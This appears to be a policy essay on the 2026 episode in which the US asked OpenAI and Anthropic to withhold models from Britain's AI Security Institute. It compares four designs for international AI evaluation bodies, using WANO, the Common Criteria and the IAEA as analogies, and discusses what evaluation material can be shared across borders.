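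Politico reported the wider request on 24 September, citing a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The official said the government wanted time to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

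An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and OpenAI declined to comment (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with the United States and both companies. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, had already told a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. He added that it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

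The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He credited weeks of talks with the American government and the developers, including a gathering that King Charles hosted in Scotland (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*).

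Cavanaugh and Camilleri give 17 days for the interruption, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the real length could be different. By 11 October, AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for 40 days, and nobody has said publicly whether it ever got that model. The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the September reports were about OpenAI and Anthropic.

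### Dependence on the developer's government

The White House asked only to review models first. But AISI often has just days with a model before its release, so a one- or two-week review in Washington could use up all of that time. If the developer then released the model on schedule, AISI would be testing a model the public could already use.

As far as anyone has reported, the request wasn't legally binding on the companies either. It may not have needed to be, since a developer has much more to lose from annoying its own government than from disappointing a foreign institute. In 2024, Adan and colleagues thought companies shared models with the American and British governments partly because those governments could put pressure on them.

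A site abroad therefore depends on the government of the developer's home country for access to models, even if its own government funds it and gives it complete freedom. Adding more foreign sites doesn't help much. If there is a 10% chance each year that the American government blocks foreign testing of American models, a body with five sites outside the United States has the same 10% chance of losing access at all five.

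A legal right to access might help, but the EU's right is clearest once a company sells a model in Europe, and a request to withhold an unreleased model would come before then. Open-weight models are the main exception, because no government can take back a model that people around the world have already downloaded.

The episode probably changed little for most of the network's members, because they had never had the kind of early access that AISI lost. When asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country using someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

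### Four designs

Several proposals would tie national institutes together more tightly. The table gives one set of rules for each.

| Design | Who votes? | Who pays? | Who sees unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with a secretariat | Core members only | Members, voluntarily at first and later perhaps by a formula | Each institute, under its own deal with the developer |
| Regional institutes | Countries in the region, on budgets and priorities but not findings | Countries in the region, according to the size of their economies | The regional institute, under a shared law or agreement |
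| Mutual recognition | Members, on which tests and institutes qualify | Each country pays for its own institute | The institute that does the test; the others see its report |
| International agency | A board of member states | Member states, through compulsory contributions | International inspectors, under a treaty |

The rules for the network follow Adan and colleagues' proposal for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Those for the agency borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The other two rows are only plausible versions, because neither has an agreed model.

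### A network with a secretariat

Adan and colleagues propose three tiers of membership:

- Core members have well-resourced institutes. They can vote, lead working groups and use everything the network shares, but they need strong cybersecurity and must help to run the network.
- Associate members are countries whose work on AI safety is just starting, or which the core members don't fully trust. They join working groups and sit in on some decisions without a vote.
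- Observers can be companies, universities, international organisations or other governments. They give expert advice on particular projects.

This would let the network include China, or some Chinese institutions, without giving them everything. It would also keep companies out of discussions about the network's priorities while using their expertise on, for example, how to document a model.

The secretariat would be small. The countries with the most developed institutes, which in 2024 meant Britain and the United States, would have permanent places, and one to three other core members would take turns. Funding could start with voluntary contributions and later follow a formula based on something like national income. Shared funds would also let poorer members join projects they couldn't otherwise afford.

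A secretariat like this could not have restored AISI's access in September, because one of its two permanent members would have been the government that asked for the models to be withheld. Adan and colleagues would probably accept this, because they advised against giving the whole network early access to models. They feared leaks and noted that the network could not make anyone comply.

The modest version lets members share methods and staff without forcing anyone to do anything, and governments are more likely to join a body that can't embarrass them. A permanent secretariat would also keep projects going if the coordinating country lost interest. At the moment, a new British government could let the network fade simply by giving the staff other work.

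### Nuclear operators after Chernobyl and Fukushima

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is a good test of whether a small central office can hold reviewers in different regions to one standard. Power companies from both sides of the Iron Curtain founded it in Moscow in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Nearly every company that runs a nuclear power station now belongs. WANO started with regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo and a coordinating office in London.

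WANO's main tool is the peer review. A team drawn largely from other power companies spends a few weeks at a plant, compares the plant's work with written objectives, and gives the operator a confidential report. WANO can't fine anyone or shut down a reactor.

The reviews came to differ because the regional centres had most of the authority. Each centre relied on the companies in its region for money and reviewers, and its governing board answered to them. The centres had the same written objectives but could differ in how often they visited and how hard they pressed, and the London office had too few people to check their reviews. The Atlanta centre worked closely with INPO, the American industry's own inspectorate, whose members were used to frequent visits and blunt grades. Reviews elsewhere could be more like a friendly exchange between colleagues.

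In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. WANO's members agreed to reforms at a meeting in Shenzhen that October:

- A plant would have a review at least every four years instead of every six.
- Reviewers would look at preparations for severe accidents, at the storage of used fuel and at some questions of design, as well as at daily operations.
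- Teams would review the companies' head offices as well as their plants.
- The London office would get more staff and more responsibility for checking that the centres worked to the same standard.

Making reviews more consistent would not by itself have prevented the Fukushima accident. Reviews at the time concentrated on how well staff ran a plant, so four equally strict centres could all have missed that the sea wall was too low. An international body for AI has to check that its sites evaluate the right things, as well as that they evaluate them in the same way.

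WANO's reform is fairly encouraging for a network with a secretariat. Its member companies gave the centre more authority without a treaty, because an accident at one company's plant hurts all of them. But they did so 22 years after founding WANO, and only after a second disaster. Governments also compete over AI, whereas power companies in different countries rarely compete for the same customers. A secretariat with a handful of staff would be in much the same position as WANO's London office before 2011. To do better, it would need people who could sit in on members' tests and repeat some of them.

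### Institutes that several countries share

Adan and colleagues also mention the suggestion that many countries could join the network through regional institutes, because it might be wasteful for each to build its own.

The savings could be large. Suppose eight countries can each spend £4 million a year, an evaluator costs £150,000, and each institute needs £2.5 million for secure computers and administration. Each country can then afford ten evaluators, or 80 in total, and most of them repeat each other's work. If the countries pool their money and the shared institute needs £5 million for computers and administration, it can afford 180 evaluators. These figures are invented, but small institutes do spend much of their money on overheads.

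Countries have done this in other fields. In 2013 the Caribbean Public Health Agency took over the work of five regional health bodies, and it now provides laboratory services to more than 20 countries and territories.

The EU's AI Office is the closest to a regional institute for frontier AI, and it can use the law to demand access because Europe is a huge market. Most other regions couldn't copy this. If eight small countries demanded access to an unreleased model, a developer might launch there later or not at all.

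A regional institute can do some of its work without unreleased models. An East African institute could test a public model in Kiswahili, Somali and Amharic on the day of its release and warn the region's banks about any scams the model wrote during testing. It could also negotiate with developers on behalf of governments that want to buy their products, since a developer can less easily ignore eight governments that refuse to buy a model without seeing its test results than one.

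The host country poses a more awkward problem, because it gets the jobs and its officials will meet the institute's director more often than other countries' officials will. The countries could appoint a director from outside the host country. They should vote on the budget but never on whether to publish a finding, so that no country can veto publication.

### Accepting another country's results

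Under mutual recognition, an institute that trusts another's result doesn't repeat the test. The best-known example, computer security's Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, dates from the late 1990s and covers about 30 countries.

The process for, say, a new firewall has four steps:

1. The company that makes the firewall chooses and pays a private laboratory that a national authority has licensed.
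2. The laboratory checks the product against published requirements, using its design documents and sometimes its source code.
3. A national certifier, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, supervises the laboratory, reviews its work and issues a certificate.
4. The other countries accept the certificate as if their own certifiers had issued it.

The other countries can read a public summary of the evaluation, but the laboratory's detailed report normally stays confidential. The national certifiers inspect one another periodically. Roughly half the members accept certificates but don't issue any.

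Members don't have to accept every certificate. The requirements have seven levels, from 1, a basic check, to 7, which includes mathematical proofs about the design. In 2014 members lowered the general limit for acceptance from level 4 to level 2, except for products that meet detailed requirements the members have written together for that type of product. Work at the higher levels depends more on a laboratory's judgement, so other countries find it harder to know how much to trust a certificate. A member can also refuse a certificate when the product will protect classified information.

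AI institutes could make a similar distinction. AISI might accept Singapore's score on an automated hacking test if both institutes had agreed on every setting, because AISI could check the logs and expect to get the same score if it ran the test itself. It would have less reason to accept another institute's statement that a model gave no help with biological weapons during two weeks of red-teaming, because that result depends heavily on who did the red-teaming.

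A certificate can also make a product seem safer than it is. In October 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate. The following August, the Blaster worm spread worldwide through a flaw in several versions of Windows, including Windows 2000. The evaluators may have done nothing wrong, because a certificate means only that a product met certain requirements in a certain set-up. AI models and their safeguards change even more often than operating systems, so a recognised result would need to include the exact version tested and an expiry date.

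The most damaging criticism of mutual recognition is that one institute's mistake spreads to all the others. A developer that can choose where to be tested will also prefer the most lenient country. The Common Criteria countries deal with this by limiting recognition and inspecting each other's certifiers. AI institutes could add a right to repeat any test.

But that right is of little use without access to the model. If the White House blocked AISI's access again, AISI would have to rely on CAISSI's results, and in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments. Mutual recognition would work better among countries that could each get the model anyway, where it would save work rather than replace lost access.

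### An agency with inspectors

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and others, 2023) discusses several international bodies, including one that would set safety standards for advanced AI, help governments implement them and perhaps monitor compliance. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield proposed a stronger body, an International AI Agency that would monitor national regulation of frontier AI. Under his proposal, countries without a certified system of regulation wouldn't be allowed to import advanced chips.

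The IAEA, Belfield's model, has a board of 35 countries with one vote each. The board takes most decisions by a simple majority, but needs a two-thirds majority to approve the budget. All members must contribute, and the United States pays the most, about a quarter of the regular budget. The agency employs its own inspectors and has safeguards offices in Tokyo and Toronto. It also sends samples to approved laboratories in member countries, so national institutions already act as its sites.

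An AI agency could work the same way. It would send a few of its own inspectors to a developer, and institutes in different countries would repeat the most important tests. Each institute would follow the agency's rules during those tests and its own government's rules the rest of the time.

The countries with the most to inspect have the least reason to accept inspection. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries must open all their nuclear material to inspection, but the five recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which civilian sites to offer. If AI followed this pattern, inspectors would have the weakest rights in the United States and China. Governments can also interfere with inspections they have accepted. In 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, as its agreement allowed.

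American consent looked unlikely in September 2026, when President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Belfield would put pressure on reluctant countries by controlling chips, since frontier developers need huge numbers of them and only a few companies can make the best ones. This could work on a country that has to import its chips, but it would work much less well on the United States, the country that caused AISI's problem, because American companies design most of the chips and the US government already restricts their export.

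A better reply is that governments change their minds. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was checking the sites it had declared. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement that gave inspectors wider access, and well over 100 countries have since brought it into force. An AI disaster could change opinions just as quickly. That is a reason to draft rules and train inspectors in advance, but not to expect an agency soon.

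### What can cross a border

The network's members haven't settled what to share. In February 2026 they agreed that others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation, but left open which details to publish, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. By the summer, Canada's institute had proposed sharing as much as possible except sensitive details such as test questions about weapons or hacking and methods for breaking safeguards (UK AISI).

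| Material | Who could receive it? | Why hold it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, testing software and definitions of an incident | Anyone | Little reason |
| Summary results | All members, then the public after a delay for repairs | Developers may refuse access if results travel widely |
| Dangerous test questions and ways around safeguards | A few institutes with secure computers | Attackers could use them, and developers could train on the questions |
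| Unreleased models | Institutes that have a deal with the developer | Theft, commercial secrets and objections from the developer's government |
| Classified findings | Governments that already share intelligence | They could reveal sources or weaknesses in national defences |

Methods are the easiest to share because an institute usually loses nothing when another one uses its software. But Adan and colleagues note that institutes may want to keep their best techniques for drawing out a model's abilities private, since a rival country could use them to get more out of its own systems.

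Summary results are harder, but there has been some progress. On 9 November 2026, after a remote meeting of governments and companies, the French presidency announced that seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, had signed a joint text supporting independent evaluations. Non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency gave no timetable or penalties, so a company could leave its worst results out by calling them sensitive. The directory would be more useful if an evaluator, rather than the developer, decided what counted as sensitive.

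Developers will probably share unreleased models with only a few institutes, because each extra copy is another opportunity for theft. An institute could still let a foreign colleague work at its own secure site, or run the colleague's test and send back the scores. Neither arrangement would have helped AISI in September unless the American government had agreed.

An institute can sometimes share classified findings in a reduced form. Intelligence agencies already write a second, less secret version of some reports for partners. An institute could tell the others that a model gives serious help with a biological weapon and that they should demand stronger filters, without saying which weapon or how the institute found out. The other institutes would have to take the warning largely on trust.

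Members could also share a record of who had access to each model, when it began and at what level, and publish it when the developer released the model. This would reveal no weapons information and very little about the model. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the British government declines to give a running commentary on which models AISI tests. Other institutes therefore had to learn from newspapers that AISI, the network's coordinator, had not received Mythos 5.1.
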